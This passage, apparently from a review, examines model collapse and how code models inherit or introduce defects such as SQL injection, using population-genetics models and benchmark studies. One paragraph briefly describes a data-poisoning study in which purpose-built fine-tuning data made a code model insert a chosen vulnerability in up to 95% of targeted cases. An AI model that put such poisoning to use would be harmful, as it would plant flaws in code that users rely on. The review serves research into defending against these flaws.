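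Overall diversity is also a poor guide to rare items, because common ones dominate the measure. The probability that an item with frequency p appears at least once among m real samples is about 1 − e^(−mp), which is 63% when m equals 1/p. A technique found in one program in 10,000 therefore needs about 10,000 real programs in every generation to have that chance of appearing. This is a minimum, since a single copy can be lost when the next model samples from this one.

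A fixed number of real samples preserves more of a topic's rare items when the samples all come from that topic. Gilestro divided the 1,000 items into ten topics. Real samples from a single topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, but the same number spread over all ten preserved only 7%.

The counting rule may apply to harmful content too. Gilestro cites experiments in which models of very different sizes learned a rare behaviour from about 250 planted documents, although the largest model saw about twenty times as much data as the smallest. Real code also brings back every variant at its original frequency, including flawed ones such as the pasted query, unless the check that admits the code can detect the flaw.

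### Networks that smooth or sharpen

Gilestro trained several kinds of network to measure how far they depart from exact copying. Two sequence generators smoothed their data, giving some probability to items that had never appeared in it. They collapsed more slowly than drift predicts but kept producing spurious variants. An image generator sharpened its data, making common items more common, and collapsed faster. Trained on its own drawings of handwritten digits, it went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations. Adding about 10% real digits each generation preserved all thirty. The exact-copying model needed only 5% real data to preserve most of its diversity, although the two tests measured different things.

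With either departure, expected frequencies no longer stay constant. Smoothing acts like mutation. It can bring back a lost safe method, but it can also introduce a defect that was not in the training data. Gilestro warns that counting surviving variants makes a smoothing network look better than it is, because the variants may survive in the wrong proportions.

Sharpening favours whatever is already common. Many developers deliberately sharpen output by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely tokens. Suppose the choice between a parameterized and a pasted query comes down to one token, and every generation of the model writes at a temperature of 0.8. If 70% of the original programs contain the pasted query, the first model writes it 74% of the time and the tenth more than 99.9%. If 30% contain it, the tenth model almost never writes it. Sharpening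 is therefore most dangerous where most existing code is wrong. It can remove a defect or make it universal within a few generations, whereas drift in a large dataset would take thousands.

### Replacing data or adding to it

Most early studies of collapse threw away all previous data after each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that the internet does not work this way, since new text joins the old. They trained small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one version of the experiment, each model's stories replaced the previous dataset. In the other, they joined a growing pool that still contained the originals. Replacement made the prediction of real stories worse with each generation. Accumulation left it as good as before or slightly better, for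 every model they tried. (The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests the loss of an original source, whoever wrote it.)

When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old data each round but let the training sets grow as fast as they did when data accumulated, the models still deteriorated, though more slowly. The larger training sets were therefore not the main reason accumulation helped. When data was replaced, models deteriorated faster at a lower sampling temperature, as expected from sharpening.

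A simple calculation accounts for all three results. Suppose each generation estimates one quantity from its training set, and each model adds a batch of equal size. Under accumulation, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the pool, so its random error moves the estimate by a tenth as much, and the squared error by a hundredth. The total squared error over the generations, in units of the first model's error, is then:

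```
replacing the data:                1 + 1   + 1   + 1    + ...   grows steadily
replacing it with ever larger sets: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4  + ...   grows slowly, without limit
accumulating:                      1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...   stays below 1.65
```

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved results of this form for linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The last sum approaches π²/6, and *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) finds the same limit in other statistical models.

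Accumulation therefore nearly stops the drift of defects. If a defect starts in 2% of programs and each generation adds 10,000 new ones, its share of the pool will typically stay within about 0.2 percentage points of 2%, however many generations follow. Accumulation is much less effective against a consistent bias. Suppose the defect's share is always one percentage point higher in a model's output than in the pool it was trained on. The second batch then raises the share in the pool by half a point, the third by a third of a point, and so on. The total increase is about 4 points after 100 generations, and the share keeps rising. Under replacement, it would rise by a full point in every generation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise finds that biased estimates speed up collapse, and that datasets have to grow faster to prevent it.

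Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found signs that rare content is lost under accumulation. When they trained image generators on photographs of faces, error still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories, a loss that may not show up in an average score.

Laboratories, however, train on only a filtered part of what has accumulated. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* also covers this case, in which the error levels off at a higher value. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reports a similar plateau in simulations where each model trains on a sample from a shared pool of real data and all earlier output. Models trained on the output of the last few generations and no real data still collapsed completely, but later.

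### The cost of a lasting synthetic share

A bounded error can still be a large one. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked what happens when a fixed share of the training data is synthetic and slightly wrong, and the dataset keeps growing. In the simplest case of their linear model, the error on real data is approximately:

```
error = (noise × number of inputs / number of examples) + (synthetic share)² × mismatch
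```

The mismatch measures the difference between the rule that generated the synthetic data and the true rule. More examples shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged, so beyond some point a larger dataset no longer helps. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and say that a synthetic share of 1% can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026), which briefly surveys the debate, gives the figure as 0.1%. The formula contains no threshold, so any share above zero leaves some permanent error.

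The permanent error may be tiny. With noise and mismatch both set to 1, a synthetic share of 1% adds 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per input. At a share of 50%, the permanent error is 0.25, which is larger than the ordinary error beyond four examples per input.

Giving the synthetic data less weight does not remove the problem. In this model, the best weight is close to zero when there is enough data. The synthetic data often harmed larger models more, because they fitted the wrong rule more closely. Experiments with image classifiers and GPT-2, an early language model, showed broadly the same pattern, although progress in the GPT-2 runs slowed without reaching a plateau.

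This result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether error grows without limit over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether a model trained on mixed data can ever match one trained on real data alone. It is also compatible with Gilestro's rule that only the number of real samples matters, because the rule concerns variety lost by chance. Ten real samples can keep many variants in circulation but cannot correct a systematic error in two million synthetic ones, because that correction depends on the share of real data. Gilestro treats the diversity that remains missing as an example of strong collapse, but that loss shrinks as the number of real samples grows, whereas the error in the formula above does not.

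### What later work has settled

Much of the dispute over model collapse came from differing definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in a review of 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it was not collapse because error had stopped increasing. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error is unlikely as long as old data stay in use. They do expect models to lose rare content, but cannot say how much or how fast.

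Later theory also shows that the permanent error can be avoided in principle. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) compared two ways of training on the same kinds of data. Shuffling real and synthetic examples together left the permanent error that Dohmatob and colleagues had found. Training on the synthetic examples first and the real ones afterwards removed it, because enough real data at the end gradually corrects what the model learned before. This resembles the usual practice of saving the best data for last. But a laboratory must know which examples are real, and with crawled code it generally does not. To correct defects, the final data would have to be clean as well as human-written.

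The type of synthetic data also matters. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Replacing a third of the web text with rephrased web pages let models reach the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets. Newly generated textbooks worked less well. A mixture with one third textbooks eventually beat web text alone, but a mixture with two thirds did worse. This may be because rephrasing keeps much of the source's content, while a new textbook depends more on what the generating model has learned. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training and measured how well models predicted English text that contained no code, so their results provide little evidence about build-up over generations.

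Models that learn by attempting tasks show a similar pattern. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixed real and synthetic training data in 13 ratios and looked for the ratio at which the success rate fell 5% below that of training on real data alone. This ratio differed about tenfold between types of synthetic data and was lowest for records of the model's own attempts, which reproduce and amplify its biases. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) found that, for a fixed number of training examples in physics and mathematics, adding a new real question helped more than adding more answers to existing ones. This fits Gilestro's emphasis on the number of real samples, since more answers to the same questions cannot supply what those questions leave out.

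Nobody has established how much human data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes the exact minimum ratio of human to synthetic data as an open question. The paper shows that an earlier bound can become meaningless for models with a very large number of possible outputs, and derives a new one. For diversity, at least, Gilestro's formula suggests a smooth rise with each additional real sample and no sharp minimum. Any recommended amount therefore depends on how much diversity, and which rare items, a developer is willing to lose.

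## A simple model of the defect load

Random sampling does not change the expected defect load. The load rises on average only if models keep adding errors, and it levels off only if something removes defective programs as fast as they appear. A short calculation, which uses invented numbers and does not come from a published study, shows when this happens. It follows a single defect, the pasted query, in a pool so large that chance has no effect.

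| Population genetics | Code written by models | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Program in the training pool | |
| Frequency of a harmful mutation | Defect load of the training pool | x |
| Mutation rate | Error rate: the chance that a model adds the defect where its examples were clean | u |
| Selection coefficient | Selection strength of the gate | s |
| Immigration | Human code, which makes up a share 1 − a of the pool and has a load of h | a, h |
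| Back mutation | Repair of defective programs | b |

Gilestro gives a longer list, in which merging two models corresponds to sex.

### New errors and a gate

Suppose at first that the previous model wrote every program in the pool, and that a share x of the programs it learned from contain the pasted query. The model repeats the habit in the same proportion. It also makes the mistake in a share u of the cases where it would otherwise have written clean code. The gate then passes a defective program 1 − s times as often as a clean one, and whatever passes becomes the next pool:

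```
load in the model's output    y  = u + (1 - u)x
load in the next pool         x' = (1 - s)y / (1 - sy)
```

Song and colleagues also describe a gate as reweighting the output by each program's chance of acceptance. They show that repeated training on accepted code alone can settle only on the programs most likely to pass. In this model, new errors prevent that because each generation brings back some of the defective programs that the gate removed.

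In each generation the clean share of the pool is multiplied by (1 − u)/(1 − sy). It stays constant when sy = u, which gives the steady state:

```
x* = u(1 - s) / (s(1 - u))
```

With an error rate u of 2% and a selection strength s of 0.5, the pasted query appears in 4% of the model's output, and the gate reduces this to about 2% in the next pool. The load in the output is u/s, the same formula as for mutation-selection balance in a haploid population.

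Haldane's principle also applies here. If clean code always passes, the gate rejects a share sy of all output, and at the balance this equals u however strong the gate is. A gate with a strength of 0.5 rejects half of the 4% of output that is defective, while a gate with a strength of 0.1 rejects a tenth of 20%. Both reject 2% of the output, but the load in the pool is 2% with the stronger gate and 18% with the weaker one. Reviewers therefore cannot tell from how often they reject a pasted query alone whether the flaw is rare or common in the code they accept.

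### Where clean code disappears

The steady state exists only if u is smaller than s. Otherwise the load climbs to 100%. The boundary, u = s, is Eigen's error threshold for a single site. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) places the threshold where the better and the worse type replace themselves equally fast. Here, a clean program always passes the gate, but only a share 1 − u of what the next model learns from clean programs stays clean. A defective program passes with probability 1 − s, and everything learned from it is defective. Clean code therefore persists if 1 − u is greater than 1 − s.

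Defects can accumulate slowly even past the threshold. With an error rate of 2% and a gate strength of 1%, an initially clean pool would take about 40 generations to become half defective. Below the threshold, the load rises continuously as the error rate increases. At a gate strength of 50%, the load is 33% when the error rate is 25% and 96% when it is 49%.

*Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* points out that the threshold exists even in an infinite population, so a larger dataset does not help. A program either contains the pasted query or doesn't, which also fits Eigen's assumption that all faulty versions are equally unfit.

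Gates detect some defects much better than others, so each defect has its own threshold. Bull and colleagues describe the equivalent in a genome, where a population facing a rising mutation rate first loses the good version at sites where a mutation does little harm, and keeps it at sites where a mutation does a lot. If models became more careless, parameterized queries would disappear from their code long before matching brackets did.

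### Human code removes the threshold

Real pools also contain code that people wrote. Let models write a share a of each new pool and people the rest, and let h be the load in the human code when it arrives. If no gate can detect the defect, the steady state is:

```
x* = (au + (1 - a)h) / (1 - a(1 - u))
```

If human code has a defect load of 5% and the error rate is 2%, the pool's load settles at 6.9% when models write 50% of the code, 19.5% when they write 90%, and 68% when they write 99%. Without human code, it would reach 100%.

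These figures depend on how many models each program in the pool has passed through. A share 1 − a comes straight from people, a(1 − a) has passed through one model, a²(1 − a) through two, and so on. Each pass introduces the defect into 2% of the programs that are still clean. The average number of passes is a/(1 − a), which is 1 when models write half the pool, 9 when they write 90% and 99 when they write 99%.

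*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves a result of the same form. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step, and it usually stops slightly early, leaving a little noise. If every generation trains on the same share of fresh data, the models approach a single limit, a mixture of the real data blurred once, twice, three times and so on. The heavily blurred versions get more weight as the fresh share shrinks, and the limit becomes pure noise only as that share approaches zero.

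The next table shows the steady load in the pool when a gate checks the models' code but not the human code. As before, u is 2% and h is 5%.

| Selection strength (s) | Models write 50% | Models write 90% | Models write 99% | Models write everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 19.5% | 68% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 6.7% | 17.2% | 51% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 6.1% | 10.9% | 16.9% | 18.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

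Only the last column has a threshold. In the others, the load changes smoothly with the strength of the gate, though steeply when there is little human code. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* includes a similar case from genetics, in which fitness declines gradually as the mutation rate rises, without a threshold.

In the bottom row, human code makes the pool worse. Once the gate is stronger than about 0.29, the models' accepted code is cleaner than the human code that joins it. Human code pulls the load towards h, which helps only if h is low.

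The recursion also shows that a short experiment can reveal little about the final load. Starting from a load of 5% and with no gate, a pool that is 90% model code reaches 9.5% after three generations, on its way to a steady state of 19.5%. A pool that is 99% model code reaches 10.5% in the same time, but its steady state is 68%. If a laboratory keeps the old pool and replaces only a tenth of it each generation, the load approaches the same steady state about ten times more slowly.

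### Repair

Programmers also turn defective programs into clean ones. Suppose that in each generation they repair a share b of the defective programs in the pool, while models add the defect to a share u of the clean ones. With no gate and no human code:

```
x' = x + u(1 - x) - bx,   which settles at   x* = u / (u + b)
```

If u is 2%, the load settles at 50% when programmers repair 2% of defective programs per generation, at 10% when they repair 18%, and at 3.8% when they repair half.

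At low loads, repair and a gate have much the same effect, but they differ when clean code is scarce. A gate can only favour clean programs that already exist, whereas repair produces new ones, so any amount of repair prevents the complete loss of clean code. Bull and colleagues find that back mutation likewise removes the strict error threshold, but that when it is very rare, the population behaves almost as if it did not occur. Similarly, a repair rate of 0.1% would leave the load at 95%.

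Only repairs that reach the next dataset count towards b.

### Rare mistakes fade and common ones grow

Apart from its new errors, the model in this recursion writes each version as often as it saw it. Sampling at a low temperature changes those frequencies. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) represents sampling at temperature T by raising each version's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.8, a defect that would appear in 10% of programs appears in 6%, while one that would appear in most programs becomes more common. Low-temperature sampling therefore works like a gate that rejects defects when they are rare and clean code when defects are common.

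The outcome then depends on the starting load. With an error rate of 2%, a temperature of 0.8, no gate and no human code, a defect that starts in fewer than about 44% of programs settles at 1.6%, while one that starts above 44% spreads to every program. If the error rate exceeds about 6%, the defect spreads to every program from any starting point. Marchi and colleagues prove more generally that low-temperature sampling in a closed loop drives models towards a few outputs, unless enough outside data keeps coming in.

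Sharpening can even produce a model that is better than its sources. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model on chess games between players rated at most 1000 and another on games between players rated at most 1300. At a temperature near zero, both models played at about 1500. They explain this as a majority vote, because weak players blunder in different ways and the good move often gets the most votes. A third model, trained on games between players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to less variety in its data.

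The vote can favour correct code even when most programs are wrong, if they are wrong in different ways. If 40% of programs handle a case correctly and the other 60% divide evenly among ten different mistakes, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises the correct share to 52%. This doesn't help with the pasted query, because programmers who make that mistake mostly make it in the same way. The missing overflow guard in C is another mistake that programmers share.

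Some evidence suggests that code models narrow what they learn. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' correct solutions to programming problems used a smaller range of algorithms than people's did. According to the paper, similar code across many projects could also lead to repeated vulnerabilities.

Laboratories can sharpen a model without meaning to. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a small language model answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which should not change the model, because the average update to its parameters is zero when it trains on exact samples of its own output. Yet the entropy of its answers, a measure of their randomness, fell by 60% over four rounds.

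Sumit and colleagues traced this to two common settings. Most of the effect came from training on each answer twice. The other setting was top-p, a sampling cut-off that drops the least likely tokens. With the cut-off at 0.95, the sampler always picks a token whose probability is 95% or more. If a single token decides between the two kinds of query, a model that would paste the query 4% of the time never does, and one that would paste it 96% of the time always does. Entropy stayed flat when the team trained on each answer once and removed the cut-off, though they tried this combination in only one run.

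### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a mutation rate, which is roughly a property of the organism, a code model's error rate depends heavily on the code surrounding what it writes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tests this in coding agents, which are models that explore a project and edit its files on their own. In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, the agents had to fill in a missing piece of code where a known memory flaw could occur. Each task had two versions, one with secure examples of similar code elsewhere in the project and one with insecure examples. The share of attempts that compiled and avoided the flaw was on average 35 percentage points lower with the insecure examples. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

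The effect was smaller when the agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated ones. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. *SoK* found little copying from a vulnerable function in the prompt, but Sun and colleagues' agents searched for code to follow and often wrote afterwards that they had followed it.

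Defects can therefore spread within a project without any training, and much faster than they would through successive training rounds. An average load also does not show how projects differ. If the pasted query is concentrated in a few projects, agents will keep adding it there but rarely elsewhere.

Models also generalise, whereas genes pass on particular sequences. The recursion assumes that a model trained on code with a defect load of x reproduces a load of x, plus new errors. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found a counterexample, in which models preferred bugs to fixes although the dataset more often contained only the fix. Learning to use parameterized queries in Python may also lead a model to use them in Java, an effect that has no equivalent in a mutation at a single site. Generalisation could therefore make u much lower or higher than a count of examples suggests.

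Each generation's model may also have a new design and different training data, but this matters less if the shared pool dominates. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) took eight models from six organisations and retrained each from its original parameters on a pool of their combined output, for five generations. All eight drifted in nearly the same direction. Common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per 1,000. When human text filled half of the pool, the models followed almost the same path but were about 1.7 generations behind a comparable run. The models were small and wrote prose, and the drift was in style, so defects in code may behave differently.

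The error rate and the gate can change from one generation to the next. If u starts at 2% and halves each generation, a load of 5% rises and levels off just under 9%, even with no gate and no human code. With a constant share of human code, it would return to 5%. Khelifa and colleagues prove the corresponding result for diffusion models, that if the leftover noise shrinks to zero over the generations, its accumulated effect disappears.

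A self-gate can weaken over time. Song and colleagues prove that when a model comes to accept everything it writes, its gate has no effect, so s falls to 0. Suppose s starts at 0.07 and weakens in proportion to the share of clean code in the pool. With an error rate of 2%, a fixed gate would hold the load at 27%, but under the self-gate the load climbs to 100%. The self-gate would need an initial strength of about 0.08, four times the threshold for a fixed gate, to hold the load steady below 100%. Sumit and colleagues found a possible sign of such a decline. Their model's accuracy on the fifth of test answers in which it was most confident fell from 87% to 80% over five rounds, so a gate based on confidence would have become less reliable.

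Engineers can also deliberately change what they select for. Gilestro notes that whoever runs a population of models decides what counts as fit, whereas fitness in nature is imposed from outside. Suppose a laboratory's pool has a load of 50% and the laboratory introduces a detector that raises s from 0 to 0.9. The load drops to 9% after one generation and 1.3% after two. A high load is therefore reversible as long as some clean code remains and somebody knows what to look for.

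### Five quantities to measure

Researchers cannot work out a model's error rate from its output alone. If 10% of its programs contain the pasted query, it may have learned from clean examples and erred 10% of the time, or it may have learned from a pool with a load of 8% and added 2 percentage points. Researchers need to know what the model trained on, or to train one on clean examples themselves.

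To measure s, researchers have to send both clean and defective programs through the gate. If it passes 90% of the clean programs and 45% of the defective ones, s is 0.5. The share a must include unlabeled model-written code. Measuring h requires code known to have been written by people, such as code from before language models. To measure b, researchers must count the repairs that reach the dataset within one generation.

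Whether the load in human code or the error rate matters more depends on how much of the pool models write. With no gate and half the pool written by models, doubling the load in human code from 5% to 10% raises the steady load from 6.9% to 11.8%, while doubling the error rate from 2% to 4% raises it only to 8.7%. When models write nine tenths of the pool, the error rate matters more. Doubling it raises the steady load from 19.5% to 30%, while doubling the load in human code raises it to 24%.

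## How code models make and inherit defects

Most studies of flawed output count the flaws in code written by a model, without separating the model's own errors from those it inherited from its training data. In a few studies, researchers have trained the same model twice on different data, which begins to separate the two.

### How often models write vulnerable code

For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from 150 vulnerabilities in real projects. They deleted the affected code and had six coding agents rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability: filling in the missing functions, rewriting whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether it withstood attacks.

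The agents' code worked in 74 to 91% of tasks, but it was both working and secure in only 16 to 25%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of working and secure code, at 25.1%. For SQL injection, 118 of 144 attempts produced a working program, and 90 of those programs let the attack through.

The agents wrote working, secure code in 34% of tasks involving memory errors, but in under 1% of tasks where the program had to keep information private. Wu and colleagues explain that checking array bounds is part of writing a good loop, but which data a program may reveal is a matter of policy. An agent that reads only the description has to infer that policy from how people will use the program.

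In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) compared 32 models from seven developers. Each model wrote 119 short functions 100 times each, and the team ran every program on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness. Among the developers' newest flagship models, the share of first attempts that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

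Every developer's newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than its oldest, but progress was uneven. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, wrote less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 worst weaknesses. Code from the newest Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships also became easier to overload. Older models' code searched for a user's text literally, but the newer models' code treated it as a regular expression, a search pattern that an attacker can design to run for a very long time. The error rate u can therefore rise for one defect while it falls for most others.

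### Why the figures differ so much

GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked but was insecure in 13% of attempts in one test and 64% in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Wu and colleagues chose places where the original developers had already made a mistake, and favoured large projects and long fixes. Santos de Moura and colleagues used short, separate functions from a benchmark older than most of the models, so some models may have seen the tasks in training. Neither figure measures the share of everyday code that is vulnerable.

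*Broken by Default* also used tasks chosen for their risk. Seven models, all older or smaller than the agents above, each answered 500 requests involving memory, arithmetic, passwords, encryption or untrusted input. A checker built by the company that ran the study flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The overall rate depends on the mix of requests, since the checker flagged 87% of programs for integer arithmetic and 25% for encryption.

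The method of detection matters just as much. For 1,055 of the flagged programs, the checker found an input that triggers the flaw by using a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. This proves that a calculation can overflow, but not that an attacker can supply the input that causes the overflow. Ordinary scanners, which look for known patterns, find far less. On a subset of 250 programs, Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 7.6%, while the company's checker flagged 64.8%. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a similar gap in an older test of GitHub Copilot, where a scanner found the expected weakness in 18% of samples and people found it in 74%.

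Limiting how many issues a reviewer may list can fix the result in advance. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had three chatbots write a total of nine office scripts and asked Claude Code to list no more than five security issues in each. It listed five for every script, 45 in total, so the finding that all three chatbots were about equally insecure is weakly supported.

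Comparisons between programming languages depend on which weaknesses a study tests. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that C was the most vulnerable language for 27 of the 32 models, but they counted tasks dedicated to memory safety separately from the rest of C. In Wu and colleagues' study, the agents secured C code more often than code in any other language, and nearly all of the C tasks concerned memory errors, which models handle comparatively well.

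### What a reminder changes

*Broken by Default* repeated 50 of its tasks with five models and added instructions to write secure code. The average share of flagged programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and for one model it rose.

Newer models responded much more to a security reminder. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks with working, secure code rose from 25% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol, by about 16 percentage points for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, and by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Three of the four models could evidently write secure code more often than they did by default. But even with the reminder, most tasks ended without a working, secure program, and the models hardly improved at keeping information private.

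The error rate therefore depends on both the request and the surrounding code. If developers routinely ask for secure code, u could fall without any change to the model or its training data.

### Does flawed training data cause flawed output?

Finished models differ in size, design and training as well as data, so comparing them cannot answer this question. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder. They trained the first on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, of which Semgrep had flagged 4.98% for a quality issue and another 0.84% for a syntax error. They trained the second on the same functions with the flagged ones removed. Both copies then generated code for the same 551,641 function descriptions.

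Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first model's functions and 2.16% of the second's. The cleaning did not noticeably reduce programming ability, as the first model solved 51% of a separate set of 164 problems and the second solved 50%.

These figures give a rough estimate of inheritance. If we take the second model's 2.16% as u and assume the first model reproduced the defects in its training data at their full rate, Semgrep should have flagged about 7.0% of the first model's functions. It flagged 5.85%, which implies that the model passed on about three quarters of the load. This estimate of u is probably too high, because both copies had already learned from two trillion tokens of earlier training data that the team could not clean.

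The average also hides large differences between kinds of flaw. The next table shows issues per 1,000 functions, calculated from the counts and percentages that Improta and colleagues report. For syntax errors, it shows the number of functions affected.

| Kind of issue | Uncleaned training data | Output after uncleaned data | Output after cleaned data | Reduction from cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
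| Best practice, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding | 37 | 33 | 8 | 75% |
| Maintainability | 14 | 87 | 25 | 71% |
| Security | 14 | 9 | 5 | 45% |
| Correctness | 4 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Syntax errors | 8 | 71 | 67 | 6% |

The model produced best-practice issues almost as often as they appeared in its training data, as the simple recursion assumes, but it produced maintainability issues six times as often. Many of these were method calls without parentheses or if statements that do the same thing whether or not the condition holds, both rare in human-written code. Cleaning the training data still removed most of them from the model's output, so a few bad examples seem to have had a disproportionate effect.

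The model introduced almost all the syntax errors itself, at a high rate, so inheritance hardly matters for this defect. A parser can reject every one. Security issues are harder to eliminate, and more than half remained after cleaning. The model's earlier training may explain this, since the model already wrote about 9 security issues per 1,000 functions before any fine-tuning.

The experiment used Semgrep both to clean the training data and to check the models' output. Flaws that Semgrep cannot detect stayed in both training sets, so the experiment does not show how strongly models inherit them. The results in *Broken by Default* suggest that there may be many such flaws.

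Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, made a similar comparison on a much smaller scale. They used Bandit to remove about 6% of 113,811 Python functions and trained one model on the full set and another on the rest. Asked for code to look up a user in a database, the first model pasted the username into the query, while the second used a parameterized query. That was the only security difference across five requests. Most of the other answers were unusable, and one repeated the same two lines 54 times. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak.

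### How much of the evidence is causal

He and colleagues reviewed 114 papers and found 14 that link broken or outdated training code to incorrect output and ten that link vulnerable training code to vulnerable output. Few of these isolate one property of the data while holding the model and its use constant. Many infer the link by examining a public dataset or comparing a model's output with old code. He and colleagues found only one paper that links training data to maintainability. It counted code smells in generated code and suggested that uncurated training data explained them, but did not test this.

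The controlled studies mostly find that better training data helps, but the size of the improvement varies widely. In one experiment, models were trained from scratch with the same design and amount of data, and removing programs that failed to compile made their output more correct. In another, training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code that people had checked by hand led to more secure and more correct code than training on an unchecked dataset about 19 times as large. In a third, two corrections to the training data were tested separately, and neither made a statistically significant overall difference.

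According to Improta and colleagues, Cotroneo and colleagues varied the share of vulnerable functions in small training sets in an older experiment and found that output became more vulnerable as the share rose. This is good evidence for a causal effect, but the sets contained fewer than 700 functions, so we can't infer how much a 1% change would matter in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### Old bugs that return

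Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, looked for inherited bugs in individual lines of code. They took 546 bugs from open-source Java projects and gave seven models the code before each bug. They then compared the next line each model wrote with the original bug and its later fix.

GPT-4o reproduced the exact fix in 151 cases and the exact bug in 152. Among its answers that resembled the bug more than the fix, 83% were exact copies of the bug. The figure was 15% for Gemma-7B and 40% for all seven models together. The models were also unusually inaccurate on these lines. GPT-4 reproduced the correct line 12% of the time, compared with 30% for similar lines that had never contained a bug.

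Guo and colleagues then generated several answers for each case and tried to pick the best one. Choosing the answer most like the others did not substantially reduce the errors. As with the pasted query, a majority vote does little to remove a mistake that recurs in the same form.

An exact match suggests memorization but doesn't prove it. The bugs come from a well-known public collection, so the models may have seen both the buggy and fixed versions in training. But the mistake may also look natural in that part of the code, as with the bugs that Al-Kaswan and colleagues studied. Guo and colleagues judged the remaining answers by how similar their text was to the bug or the fix, without running the code.

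*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes an experiment in which Asare and colleagues tested Copilot in situations where programmers had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ code. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability more often than the fix, but less consistently than a human developer would, so a model can copy old mistakes without being worse than its sources.

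Newer agents still seem to recall flawed code. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues examined 20 failed attempts by each of the six agents. Claude Fable 5 copied the original projects' code word for word most often, including its vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol also often rebuilt the original from memory, and occasionally replaced a strict check with a looser one. Because the experts looked only at failures, these cases do not show how often memory helped an agent write secure code.

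### Where inheritance is weak

Some vulnerable training data has little effect on the code a model writes. In *Poison with Style*, a study of deliberate attacks on code models, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning on vulnerable open-source code did little to make models write vulnerable code. They attribute this to the low quality of the examples and the wide variety of things the programs did. Fine-tuning on a purpose-built dataset, however, made one model write a chosen weakness in up to 95% of the cases the attack targeted.

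This is hard to reconcile with the simple rule that a model reproduces defects at the rate it sees them. A model probably reproduces a flaw more easily if it always appears in the same form and the same kind of program than if it is scattered among unrelated programs. The pasted query is close to the first case, since many applications build it in almost the same way. A model is much less likely to reproduce a logical error specific to one company's billing rules.

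The library a program uses can also matter more than the model's general knowledge of a weakness. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested programs that load data in YAML, a common text format. A malicious file can run an attacker's code if the program uses an unsafe loading function. Of the working Python programs, 80% were vulnerable, mostly because they used the unsafe function that the prompt had imported. None of the working JavaScript programs were vulnerable, because their library is safe by default.

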